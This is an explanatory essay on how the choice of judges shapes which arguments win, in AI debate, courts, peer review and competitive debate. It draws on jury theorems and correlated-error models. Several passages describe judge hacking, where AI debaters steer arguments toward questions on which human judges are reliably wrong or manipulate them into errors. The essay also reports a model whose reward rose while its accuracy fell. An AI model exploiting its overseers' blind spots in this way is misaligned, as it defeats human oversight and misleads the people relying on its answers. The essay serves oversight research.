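# How the choice of judges affects which arguments win: expert and lay judges in debate, courts, peer review and AI oversight

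## Why it matters who judges an argument

In courts, scientific journals and debating competitions, some people present arguments and others decide which to accept. These judges vary widely. A jury consists of citizens without legal training, while a journal editor sends a manuscript to specialists in the author's field. Since 2018, researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems, have proposed supervising AI in a similar way, with AI systems as the advocates. An *oversight game* is any procedure in which AI systems make arguments and a judge's verdict decides which answer the developer accepts or rewards. Because the systems learn to produce whatever wins, choosing the judge is part of designing the AI.

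### Supervising work that people cannot check

Developers train AI models partly by having people score or compare outputs, then shifting the model towards outputs that score well. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter every stage of this process, from the choice of data to the auditing of AI systems. They list the limits of supervisors' expertise as one of five bottlenecks. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the simple example of a model that may write a program for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of rewarding good behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge for themselves.

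The volume of AI output makes it harder to judge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics preprints by an internal model, covering 372 problems, and withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematics can at least be checked by computer, but a policy recommendation or a research plan usually cannot, and human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks like these (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026).

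Arguments might help a judge because following a criticism is often easier than finding it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei compare this to the board game Go in *AI safety via debate* (2018). An amateur cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can watch two professionals play the game out and count the score.

### Debate and consultancy

In *AI debate*, two AI systems, often copies of one model, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, to defend their own answer or criticise the other's. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, and training pushes each system towards whatever raises its chance of winning.

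Irving and colleagues give the example of two AI systems debating where a judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge has settled one point about passports, which might not have come up without the debate, instead of comparing the two places in every respect. This is enough to decide the question if a strong opponent would have chosen a better line of argument had one existed.

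In the 2018 design, the systems choose their own answers and may agree. Many later experiments instead assign the right answer to one side and a wrong answer to the other, so researchers can score the judge against *ground truth*, an answer known independently of the verdict.

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the adviser one of two answers at random, so the adviser was right half the time. The judge questioned the adviser and decided when to stop and which answer to believe. The adviser could present only the favorable evidence, and facts against the assigned answer would come up only if the judge thought to ask. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's word allowance to show judges as much text per round as in a debate, so the main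 difference was the lack of an opponent. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human ratings, where one system speaks and nobody contradicts it. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, such training teaches a model only to sound truthful.

The judges answered questions about short stories that only the debaters and advisers had read. This arrangement, called *information asymmetry*, lets an ordinary person stand in for a future supervisor who knows less than the AI they supervise.

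### A claim about judges as well as debaters

The 2018 proposal rests on the premise that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical matter, and it may hold in some settings but not others. The premise also depends on the judge, because a refutation wins only if the judge recognises it as one. A judge who badly wants to see Bali may dismiss the passport problem, and the system that raised it then loses despite telling the truth.

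The mathematics behind the proposal depends on the judge in the same way. Suppose the judge is a fast computer program *H* that returns yes or no. Working alone, *H* can settle only the questions it can compute. With one advocate, it can say yes to a question *q* whenever *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes for some statement *x*. With two, the first advocate wins only if some statement *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) yes for every possible reply *y*. Further rounds add more alternating statements and replies. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfectly played debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. In the theorem, however, *H* can be chosen to suit the problem, whereas human judges already have their own habits.

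Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They also note that judges may have to check a step in a proof whose terms they do not understand, or combine many weak pieces of evidence when a debate follows only one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues similarly that debate lacks a good way to add up correlated pieces of evidence. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter public account of Irving and colleagues' paper, Amodei and Irving concede that humans "might simply be poor judges".

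In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) called for experiments to test how well debate works with human judges. They suggest that debate could help a biased judge who is willing to adjust, but could strengthen the bias of a judge who welcomes statements that confirm it. Debate may also work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they offer this only as an intuition. They proposed starting with human debaters instead of AI systems. Two specialists would debate a question on which their field agrees, with one of them lying, and a layperson would judge.

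In an early informal debate about a question from theoretical computer science, the layperson present believed the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Irving and Askell themselves say that two informal games are not data, but in the first, a true argument lost for a reason unrelated to either debater's knowledge of the subject.

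### The novice and the two experts

Philosophers recognized the problem of judging experts well before anyone proposed AI debate. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces it to Plato, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In Goldman's version, two supposed experts disagree and a novice must decide which deserves more trust. A fellow specialist could compare their claims with prior knowledge of the subject. But the novice has no opinions on the subject, or none worth relying on, and much of what the experts say is *esoteric*, meaning the novice cannot establish whether it is true.

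The first of the five cues Goldman considers is the arguments themselves. A novice who cannot check the premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and may take this as a sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman thinks this inference is reasonable but delicate, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

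Next come agreement from other experts and the appraisals of third parties, including formal credentials. Numbers can mislead here. If expert X believes a hypothesis H, the agreement of a second expert Y adds evidence only when

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Disciples who repeat whatever their master thinks fail this test, however many of them there are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but disputes the general principle Goldman uses to argue for this.

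The fourth cue is whether an expert has an interest in the conclusion. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can often find out who funded a report. A bias common to a whole discipline is much harder to see, because the colleagues and credentials a novice might use to detect it come from the same discipline.

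Goldman suggests that the last cue, an expert's past record, may be the best. Laypeople can't assess an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when it is made, but they can see on the day whether it was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something about the subject. However, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right.

Most of these cues are missing in AI debate. Two copies of one model have the same credentials, record and interest in winning, so the judge has little to go on except the arguments and how they are delivered. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways of choosing between experts, assessing the issue or assessing the people, and describes the first as extremely unpromising for a novice. AI debate relies on the first, and makes it more plausible by narrowing the issue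 until the judge can handle it. If the narrowing fails, the judge is left to rely on the polish Goldman warned about.

### Four things people mean by an expert judge

It might seem to follow that the judges should be experts. But the word covers at least four things, which need not go together.

*Subject expertise*, or knowledge of the matter in dispute, is different from skill at weighing opposed accounts. A cardiologist on the jury in a case about a heart operation has plenty of subject expertise but may never have had to weigh two opposed accounts before. Irving and Askell warn against assuming that expertise brings this skill, and mention evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

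Practice in judging is that skill, and people can have it without the knowledge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put 30 recruits through training and a test, then kept the 21 who did best on agreement with other judges and on the quality of their explanations. None of them could see the stories they had to answer questions about. (Agreement is a convenient filter where nobody knows the right answer, but judges who share a mistake also agree.)

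An *insider judge* belongs to the same community of practitioners as the contestants and shares its conventions. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the same 19 people served as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. As judges, they knew how debaters argue but had not read the story at issue.

Finally, the contestants may have chosen the judge. Two companies disputing a collapsed roof might choose as arbitrator a retired judge with long practice who knows no engineering and has never worked in construction. Being chosen can itself influence a judge. Goldman points out that a witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly has a financial reason to testify strongly, and an arbitrator who hopes for further appointments has a similar reason to keep the parties happy.

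A *lay judge* has no special training in the subject or in the contest's conventions, so comparisons of experts with lay judges tend to change several things at once. Specialist reviewers may recognise a bad argument because of their knowledge. But if they favour work written in their field's house style, the more likely cause is that they belong to the field, and hiring more specialists would make the problem worse. In practice, outcomes depend on the *judge pool*, the whole set of people or models who may be called on, and on the rules for recruiting and assigning them.

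### Arguing once and training on verdicts

A barrister who faces a jury only once has to guess what will persuade it. A wrong guess may lose the case, but the jury disbands after the trial, so its preferences have little effect on how the barrister argues in later cases.

When an AI system is trained on a judge's verdicts, it produces an argument, the judge gives a verdict, and the training algorithm makes whatever preceded a win slightly more likely next time. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Suppose a judge faced with two equally good arguments prefers the one with more technical vocabulary 55 times in 100. This preference has a modest effect in a single contest, but over a long training run, technical vocabulary ends up in nearly every argument unless something counteracts it, whether or not it helps anyone understand. This can happen without anyone intending it and without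 the system having any notion of deceiving anyone. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed a harmful case, in which a model trained without an opponent earned rising reward from its judge while its answers became less accurate.

Developers may also spread judges' preferences to debates those judges never see. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. The model would then learn any preference the human judges share and apply it to more debates than they could judge themselves.

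The same reasoning applies to testing judges. Irving and Askell note that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters even if more practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. A useful test therefore needs debaters who have had time to study the judges. Human contests partly meet this condition, because competitive debaters, trial lawyers and scientific authors face the same kinds of judge year after year and adapt to them, though far more slowly than a model in training.

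No single kind of evidence settles who judges best. Theory can establish when a judge's mistakes become worth exploiting, but not how often real judges make them. Debaters and coaches can report what they do to win before a particular panel, which is good evidence of *gamesmanship* (winning by exploiting the rules or the judges' habits) but poor evidence of who was right. Records from courts and journals cover decisions with real consequences and can show where two kinds of judge disagree, though there is usually no ground truth to show which was wrong. Laboratory experiments can vary one feature, such as jargon, and hold the rest fixed, but the cases are artificial and the stakes are low. Using tests with known answers, researchers can score lay crowds and specialists on the same questions, but only on questions that somebody has already answered. Only training runs let researchers watch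 a system adapt to its judge over thousands of verdicts, and the judge in those runs is often another AI model.

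## Theory: when a judge's mistakes become a winning strategy

Taking a vote is an old remedy for unreliable judges. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how much more likely a majority is to be right than a single voter. The same arithmetic shows when a vote makes a wrong decision more likely, and what changes when one party can choose the question the judges decide.

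### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number *n* of judges choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each judge is right with the same probability *p*. The judges also err independently, so learning that one judge got a case wrong reveals nothing about the others. The majority is right whenever more than half the judges are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

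Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. As *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem, the majority's accuracy rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty whenever *p* is above one half.

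When each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority verdict less accurate. If each judge is right 40% of the time, a panel of three is right 35.2% of the time, a panel of eleven about 25% and a panel of 101 about 2%. Two judges added to an existing panel can change its verdict only if the panel has split by a single vote and both new judges side with the minority. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the new judges correct three wrong verdicts for every two right ones they overturn, and at 40% that ratio is reversed.

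The theorem also implies that a majority vote of about 65 independent laypeople, each right 60% of the time, is as accurate as one specialist who is right 95% of the time. If only two of these laypeople join the specialist and all three have an equal vote, accuracy falls from 95% to about 82%, because the laypeople outvote the specialist whenever they are both wrong. *Jury Theorems* treats such differences in competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups judge better.

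### Why judges err together

Independence is the less plausible of Condorcet's two assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". A secret ballot stops judges from copying each other, but they may still have read the same misleading document, learned the same method or sat in the same hot room. *Jury Theorems* calls these common causes. They usually push errors in the same direction, so if one judge has believed a lying witness, the others probably have too.

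A *shared error* is a mistake that many members of a judge pool make on the same question, so adding judges does not remove it. Insiders can share errors because they have the same training and conventions. Laypeople can also share errors, because they have a language, a school curriculum and popular misconceptions in common. In an oversight game, jurors can also share errors because they all read the same exchange, which the debaters wrote.

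Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this by letting a judge's chance of being right vary with the circumstances of the case. Some cases are easy, meaning each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and some are misleading. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of easy cases plus half the share of cases on which each judge is equally likely to be right or wrong. They describe large crowds as "fallible but better than small groups".

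This changes what an average score means, because judges can average 60%, as before, while being right 70% of the time on four questions in five and only 20% of the time on the fifth. A majority vote of eleven such judges gets about 74% of all questions right, close to Condorcet's 75%, but adding more judges will never raise that above 80%. The panel beats a single judge on average only because it does better on the easy questions. On the misleading ones, a single judge is right 20% of the time and a panel of eleven about 1%.

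### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians summarise shared error with a correlation, ρ, between the mistakes of two judges. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges always err together. If each vote has variance σ², the average of *n* votes has variance (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. Setting this equal to the variance of a smaller, fully independent panel gives that panel's size:

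effective panel size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eleven judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to 11/3, or about 3.7, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind helps less and less, because the equivalent number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven model families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of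 the time. More sophisticated weighting of the votes barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *SLMJury* (2026) found a similarly small gain among smaller models: its best jury of three scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge.

People may do better. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. But the estimate treats the majority view of 100 people as correct, so if most of them made the same mistake, the few who avoided it would be marked wrong. The estimate therefore cannot detect widely shared mistakes, which matter most for a lay crowd.

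The effective panel size also leaves out how errors are spread across questions. Suppose every judge is wrong on 20% of questions and the correlation between judges' errors is 0.2. If each judge errs about 38% of the time on half the questions and about 2% of the time on the other half, a very large panel will almost never be wrong, because most of its members will be right on every question. But if each judge errs slightly more than half the time on 26% of the questions and about 9% of the time on the rest, a very large panel will be wrong on 26% of questions, which is worse than one judge working alone.

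An informal forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, uses a standard inequality to show that the second pattern is the worst possible for those two figures. The note is about pieces of evidence within a debate, but the same algebra applies to judges. It also points out that checking each item separately doesn't reveal correlated failures, because items that all fail together can have the same individual error rates as items that fail independently. Likewise, two judges who each score 80% on a test might share every mistake or none, and the only way to find out is to ask both the same questions.

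### When a debater picks the question

Condorcet's judges face whatever cases arrive. In a debate, the topic may be fixed, but a debater still partly controls what the judge must decide by choosing which claims to make and which to contest. The verdict may then depend on one narrow point, like the passport in the holiday example.

The table uses invented numbers to compare two panels of eleven judges. The insiders are all wrong on the same 5% of questions and right on the rest. Each layperson is wrong on 20% of questions, independently of the others. In the last two rows, all the laypeople are wrong on the same small share of questions, and each is independently wrong on 20% of the rest.

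| Illustration: how often the verdict is wrong | One judge, random question | Eleven judges, random question | Eleven judges, debater picks the worst question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, same 5% wrong | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Laypeople, independent errors | 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Laypeople, 2% shared error | 21.6% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Laypeople, 5% shared error | 24% | 6.1% | 100% |

One insider is four times as reliable as one layperson, but on random questions the lay panel becomes more accurate than the insiders once it has seven members. A debater who chooses the question can pick from the 5% that the insiders get wrong, while independent laypeople have no shared errors to exploit. The lay panel's advantage against such a debater depends entirely on that independence. If the laypeople share an error on only 2% of questions, their panel is still more accurate on average, but it is just as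 exposed as the insiders to a debater who can find those questions. If they share an error on 5%, the panel is slightly less accurate than the insiders on random questions and still no safer against such a debater.

The kind of independence the laypeople have also matters. A debater cannot predict their mistakes if these are momentary slips. But if each person has lasting blind spots that are independent of everyone else's, six or more of the eleven will by chance be wrong on about 1.2% of questions, and a debater who knew exactly who was on the panel could look for those questions. Drawing the jurors at random after the debaters have finished arguing would prevent this, but would not protect against an error the whole pool shares.

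*Judge hacking* means winning by steering an argument to points on which the judge is reliably wrong. Irving and colleagues described a simple case in which one side opens with a false statement that the judge believes, and the other side can refute it only from premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) later suggested that a debater might exploit a "bug" in the human judge, much as it might exploit one in the software running the debate, and left open how badly debate fails as judges depart from the ideal. After training debaters themselves, Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict what the debaters can do.

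The table's last column overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes one debater has complete control of the argument. In a real debate, the opponent can try to bring the argument back to points the judge gets right. Whether this works depends on whether the truth can be established without relying on points the judge gets wrong.

### Irving's model of a judge who is sometimes wrong

Irving (2025) turned this into a mathematical condition in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. In the model, debate is a shortcut through a huge calculation that would consult people on a great many small questions. The full calculation would give a safe answer but be impractical to carry out. So two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue about which part of it matters, and a person answers only the questions their argument leads to.

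The model represents the person as an *oracle*, a function H that takes a question *x* and returns a probability for each possible answer. Random slips are manageable, because one can ask again and take the most common answer. A systematic error comes back every time. Irving therefore assumes that there are not too many systematic errors, without assuming that anyone knows where they are: H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. (A distribution here is a specification of how often each question comes up.)

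Alice tries to convince the judge that a claim is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Irving adds a rule that lets Bob pick a set of questions and, whenever the debate reaches one of them, replace the person's answer with any other. The set may cover no more than a fraction ε of the questions in μ.

This handicap protects against judge hacking because Bob's set can include every question that people get wrong. Alice gains nothing by leading the debate to one of them, since Bob will correct the answer. But Bob can also overrule answers that were right, so Alice needs an argument that holds whichever set he picks. If both have unlimited computing power, then in equilibrium Alice wins exactly when such an argument exists.

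Say Alice claims that a bridge is safe, and her whole case depends on a person's judgement that one load test was done properly. Bob can overrule that judgement and win, even if the bridge is safe. If Alice can also point to an engineering calculation and the record of similar bridges, each sufficient by itself, Bob must overrule all three and may not be allowed that many overrulings. The rule rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones that depend on a human mistake.

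Real AI systems have limited computing power, and Bob's set would be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the argument begins. Asking Cliff about any question shows whether Bob would overrule it. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether it overrules too many, and resetting Cliff after each question keeps its answers consistent. But Cliff would have to work out in advance where a very long argument might go, which is difficult. Irving expects some useful guarantee to hold when the debaters have limited computing power, but "not with confidence".

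### Which questions count, and how many are wrong

The larger gap in the model is μ, the distribution of questions. Irving describes two candidates: a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, and the distribution that trained debaters produce, the questions on which their debates end. The two may have little in common. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and training leads debaters to end nearly every debate on one of those questions, the judge will be wrong nearly every time, even though people are still 99% reliable on ordinary questions.

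Researchers can observe the second distribution by watching the trained systems, whereas they may not know the first at all. But observing which questions arise doesn't show how often people answer them correctly. The second distribution also changes as the debaters improve, so an error rate measured halfway through training may be out of date by the end.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for an AI system doing research inside an AI company, and it requires human judgements to reward correct answers reliably enough "over the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". They make this easier to satisfy by leaving out questions of value and keeping to a domain where they expect people to have less systematic bias, so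 the choice of domain, like the choice of judge, is partly a way to keep ε small.

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could find out what ε is, since many important questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with. Irving suggested roughly two options. Sometimes a team with more expertise and time can produce a better answer, and comparing it with the ordinary judge's answer helps estimate ε if μ is known, though Irving concedes that μ is hard to determine. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.

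Irving says the second option "isn't amazing", and it doesn't answer the objection, because the point at which a system stops being useful need not depend on how often people are wrong. The first option is better, but if the expert team shares the judge's mistaken belief, the two will agree and the error won't be counted. A team of insiders is therefore good at catching mistakes a lay judge makes out of ignorance, but poor at catching those that come from the conventions of its own field.

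Wei Dai raised a second difficulty but was unsure how far it applied. Bob's allowance is a fraction of all questions, but only a tiny fraction of all questions bear on any one dispute. Bob might therefore be able to overrule every relevant answer, including all three that support the bridge, and Alice would lose even with an excellent argument. Irving's reply addressed how to set ε but left this point open. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that a fixed error rate is too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Manipulation pushes errors in a chosen direction, so a debater may be able to create mistakes as well as find them.

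### Debate before a jury

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, has proposed changing the judge instead of the rules. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) describes supervising capable AI as a hard version of what economists call the principal–agent problem, the problem of getting someone to act on your behalf when you can't fully monitor them. Voudouris argues that a judge's systematic errors leave debate open to exploitation because debaters can target them. The proposed partial remedy is *debate by jury*, in which several people judge each debate.

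Voudouris also notes that juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but that combining votes can amplify the error when jurors share a bias. By Condorcet's formula, if each juror has a 60% chance of being wrong on a question, a jury of eleven will be wrong about 75% of the time. A debater arguing for the wrong answer to such a question would therefore have a better chance of winning before the jury than before a single judge.

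A shared error can mislead a jury even if only some of the jurors make it. Suppose four of eleven jurors come from one community and are certain to be wrong on a question, while the other seven each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Two more wrong votes are then enough for a majority, so the jury is wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 1.2% if all eleven had an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Mixing several kinds of people protects a jury only if each group that shares a blind spot is small.

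Letting jurors talk to each other has mixed effects. According to *Jury Theorems*, discussion gives each juror more information and more perspectives, but also makes jurors more alike. A juror who noticed a trick can explain it to the others, but a confident juror who missed it can mislead them. AISI lists pooling several people's ratings and letting raters confer first as open problems. It also suggests giving more weight to confident judgements, which would help if people are less confident when they are wrong, but they may all be sure of a misconception they share.

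Juries, like single judges, need to be tested against debaters who have had time to study them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more limited test, in which debaters argued for fixed statements assigned to them. Its findings therefore concern how well judges do on average, not how well they do on the worst claims an opponent could reach. In the illustration above, the table's second and third columns show this difference.

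### When past winners become the judges

So far the judge pool has stayed fixed while debaters adapted to it. In many human contests the pool changes too, because people who did well return as judges, as former debaters often do in competitive debate. This can turn a small preference among judges into a large one even if nobody tries to exploit it.

As another illustration with invented numbers, suppose half the contestants in a competition use heavy jargon, half speak plainly, and every contest pairs one of each. Each side is equally likely to have the better case. At the start, 10% of judges always vote for jargon and the rest always pick the better case. A fifth of the judges retire after each season. Contestants who used jargon vote for jargon when they become judges, and plain speakers vote for the better case.

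If *x* is the share of judges who favour jargon, the jargon side wins a fraction (1 + x)/2 of contests. When all the new judges are past winners, the share in the following season is

next x = 0.8x + 0.2 × (1 + x)/2

It rises from 10% to 19% after one season and 27% after two. The table compares the result after ten seasons with the results of two other ways of finding new judges.

| Illustration: who replaces retiring judges | Judges who favour jargon after ten seasons | Contests won by the better case |
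|---|---|---|
| The public, of whom 10% favour jargon | 10% | 95% |
| Any former contestant | 46% | 77% |
| Past winners only | 69% | 66% |

Most of the damage comes from recruiting contestants as judges, since half of them use jargon. Choosing only the winners does further damage, which grows over time: the middle row can never pass 50%, while the bottom row approaches 100%. Every judge in this model votes honestly for what they learned to regard as good debating, and the results seem to confirm their view because people who debate that way keep winning.

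The model leaves out two things that could weaken the result. First, past winners may be much better than the public at following a difficult argument. If judges drawn from the public picked the better case less than 66% of the time, rather than the 95% assumed here, the pool of past winners would still be the better choice after ten seasons. Second, contestants would learn to use jargon. Once everyone used it, it would no longer give either side an advantage, and the better case would start winning again. Newcomers who had not learned the style would still be at a disadvantage, however good their arguments were.

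Whether a preference spreads in this way, and how quickly, depends on figures that can't be derived from a theorem. The same is true of the earlier comparison between insiders and laypeople. If the insiders shared errors on 1% of questions instead of 5%, they would beat the panel of eleven independent laypeople on random questions. If the laypeople shared any blind spot, a debater who found it would beat them too. We have to observe real judges to learn how large their errors are and how much they overlap.

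## Competitive debate: what insiders report and how judge pools changed

American universities have held debating contests for more than a century, and the students study their judges and adapt to them, as the theory assumes. They may argue one topic for months before many different judges, and their coaches have written candidly about what wins.

These contests can show what wins before a particular kind of judge, but not whether the truth wins, because organisers assign the sides and the topics seldom have a known answer. In most formats debaters know before the round whether they must support the topic (the affirmative) or oppose it (the negative), and in one format they flip a coin, according to *Judging Debate*, a guide from the National Speech & Debate Association, the main American high-school league. Suppose 40 pairs of teams debate the same topic and the affirmative wins 22 times.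 If the topic has a right answer, at least 18 verdicts went to the wrong side, yet every judge may have done the job properly by choosing the better debaters.

### One topic before two kinds of judge

In *"Debate" is not an activity*, Elasky (2025) argues that the word covers two very different contests. In *lay debate*, parents and other volunteers judge, and debaters speak at a normal pace and appeal to common sense. In *flow debate*, experienced judges track every argument from speech to speech in notes called the flow. Elasky, a former debater who also judges, prefers flow debate and gives the fullest recent defence of it.

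One high-school topic in early 2019 was that the United States ought not to provide military aid to authoritarian regimes. Before lay judges, both sides would probably interpret the topic broadly and argue about whether a democracy should arm dictators. Before a flow judge, the affirmative might defend only an end to arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Its first speech would consist almost entirely of quoted evidence, read at two or three times normal speed. The negative would need to have prepared for that plan and every other plan the topic allows.

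Speaking very fast, which debaters call *spreading*, helps with flow judges because they usually treat an unanswered, or *dropped*, argument as conceded. If every speech lasts eight minutes and every argument or answer takes 50 words, a speaker can make 24 arguments at 150 words a minute, roughly the pace of conversation, and 56 at 350 words a minute. An opponent who replies to the faster speaker at the slower pace will drop 32 arguments. A flow judge has a written record of all 32 omissions. A lay judge with few notes may remember only that the faster speaker was hard to follow, and the slower opponent can win by answering the two or three points that seemed to matter.

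Nobody seems to have carefully measured how fast debaters speak. *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (Corbit, 2017), a doctoral dissertation critical of fast speaking, mentions 450 words a minute without giving a measurement. A university debate director told The Spokesman-Review in 2025 that competitors were "probably" speaking at 350.

Flow debaters can also argue about the rules of the debate itself, which they call *theory*. The negative might object that a plan about two countries is unfair and should lose whatever its merits, because nobody can prepare for every possible pair of regimes. A flow judge may accept that this objection must be settled before the plan's merits, and an affirmative that doesn't answer it can lose the round on it. A lay judge who expects a debate about arms sales is more likely to think the negative has changed the subject.

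A *critique*, which debaters often spell "kritik", attacks the assumptions behind the topic or the other team's case. Elasky traces critiques to Marxism, feminism, psychoanalysis and other theories that students usually meet in graduate school. The negative team might argue that the arms-sales plan assumes America has the right to decide which governments are legitimate. Judges who know these theories, and who accept that a debate can be decided on its premises, may find this a serious objection, but a lay judge hears unfamiliar vocabulary and gets no help in deciding whether to sell the arms.

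Debaters also study lay judges. Debate Central, a site for students, advises them to slow down and avoid jargon in front of these judges, even when their opponents do neither, and says this usually wins. That is good practice for public speaking, but lay judges can also base a decision on very little. Davis, in *Burning Bridges*, repeats a story Kansas coaches tell about a semi-final judge who took a phone call during the first speech, then voted against the affirmative because its case was confusing.

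### Baldwin's case against insider judges

Jason Baldwin had won more national titles than anyone before him in Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format that deals mostly with moral questions. In 2003, by then a coach and a doctoral student in philosophy, he argued that students who argued clearly at elite tournaments were losing to students who knew less but were more willing to exploit the conventions and please a "clubby" group of judges.

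Baldwin described the debaters' tactics. Some read long lists of trivial objections that their coaches had written, hoping the opponent would run out of time before answering them all. Others defined the topic so oddly that it could hardly be contested. Many built chains of cause and effect that ended in a vague harm to "societal welfare" and had so many links that no single one got much scrutiny. He thought that after a typical round of this kind, an ordinary educated listener would say that neither speaker had given a good reason to believe or reject the topic.

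Baldwin blamed the way tournaments found their judges. Overworked coaches had stopped judging and hired recent ex-debaters, mostly college-aged, to replace them. He thought these judges were very bright but bored with the topics, so they rewarded novel arguments about debate itself. Some sold ready-made arguments to students and then judged those students. One had defended jargon in print because it "solidifies our existence as an elite group". The coach Kenneth Grodd reported the same hiring practice that year in policy debate, in which two-person teams argue about government policy. He wrote in Rostrum, a magazine for debate coaches, that veterans who no longer wanted to judge were paying students who understood the current style to do it.

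This resembles the earlier model in which past winners become judges and vote honestly for the style that brought them success. Baldwin added that contestants could also remove judges who disagreed, because large tournaments had begun to let students and coaches rank the judges and *strike* (veto) some of them. An acquaintance of his who had criticised the new style volunteered at a big Texas tournament that he had once won, and on the last day teams struck him from every panel.

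Baldwin conceded that his evidence would look anecdotal to others. He had also succeeded under an older style, so he may have mistaken a change in taste for a decline. Davis, who had coached for more than twenty years, noticed that judges who had new ideas when they were young regularly complained about the young once they were old. But Baldwin is very unlikely to have been a sore loser, and Grodd described the same staffing practice in another format.

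### The defence: research, open evidence and rebuttal

Elasky sees the same specialisation as the source of flow debate's value. Because the affirmative can choose among many plans, both sides have to read widely. Over a debating career, a student may spend thousands of hours reading journal articles, books and newspapers, whereas preparing a topic for lay judges can take 50 hours or less. Elasky thinks competition then pushes debaters towards the truest arguments.

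Flow debaters also post the arguments and evidence they have already used on a public website, and the affirmative tells the negative before the round which plan it will defend. This makes it harder to win by surprise or by misquoting a source. Sharing evidence addresses well Baldwin's complaint that judges let debaters cite evidence by an author's surname without examining it. It does less to address his complaint that students bought arguments instead of doing their own research, because a public archive also makes borrowing easier.

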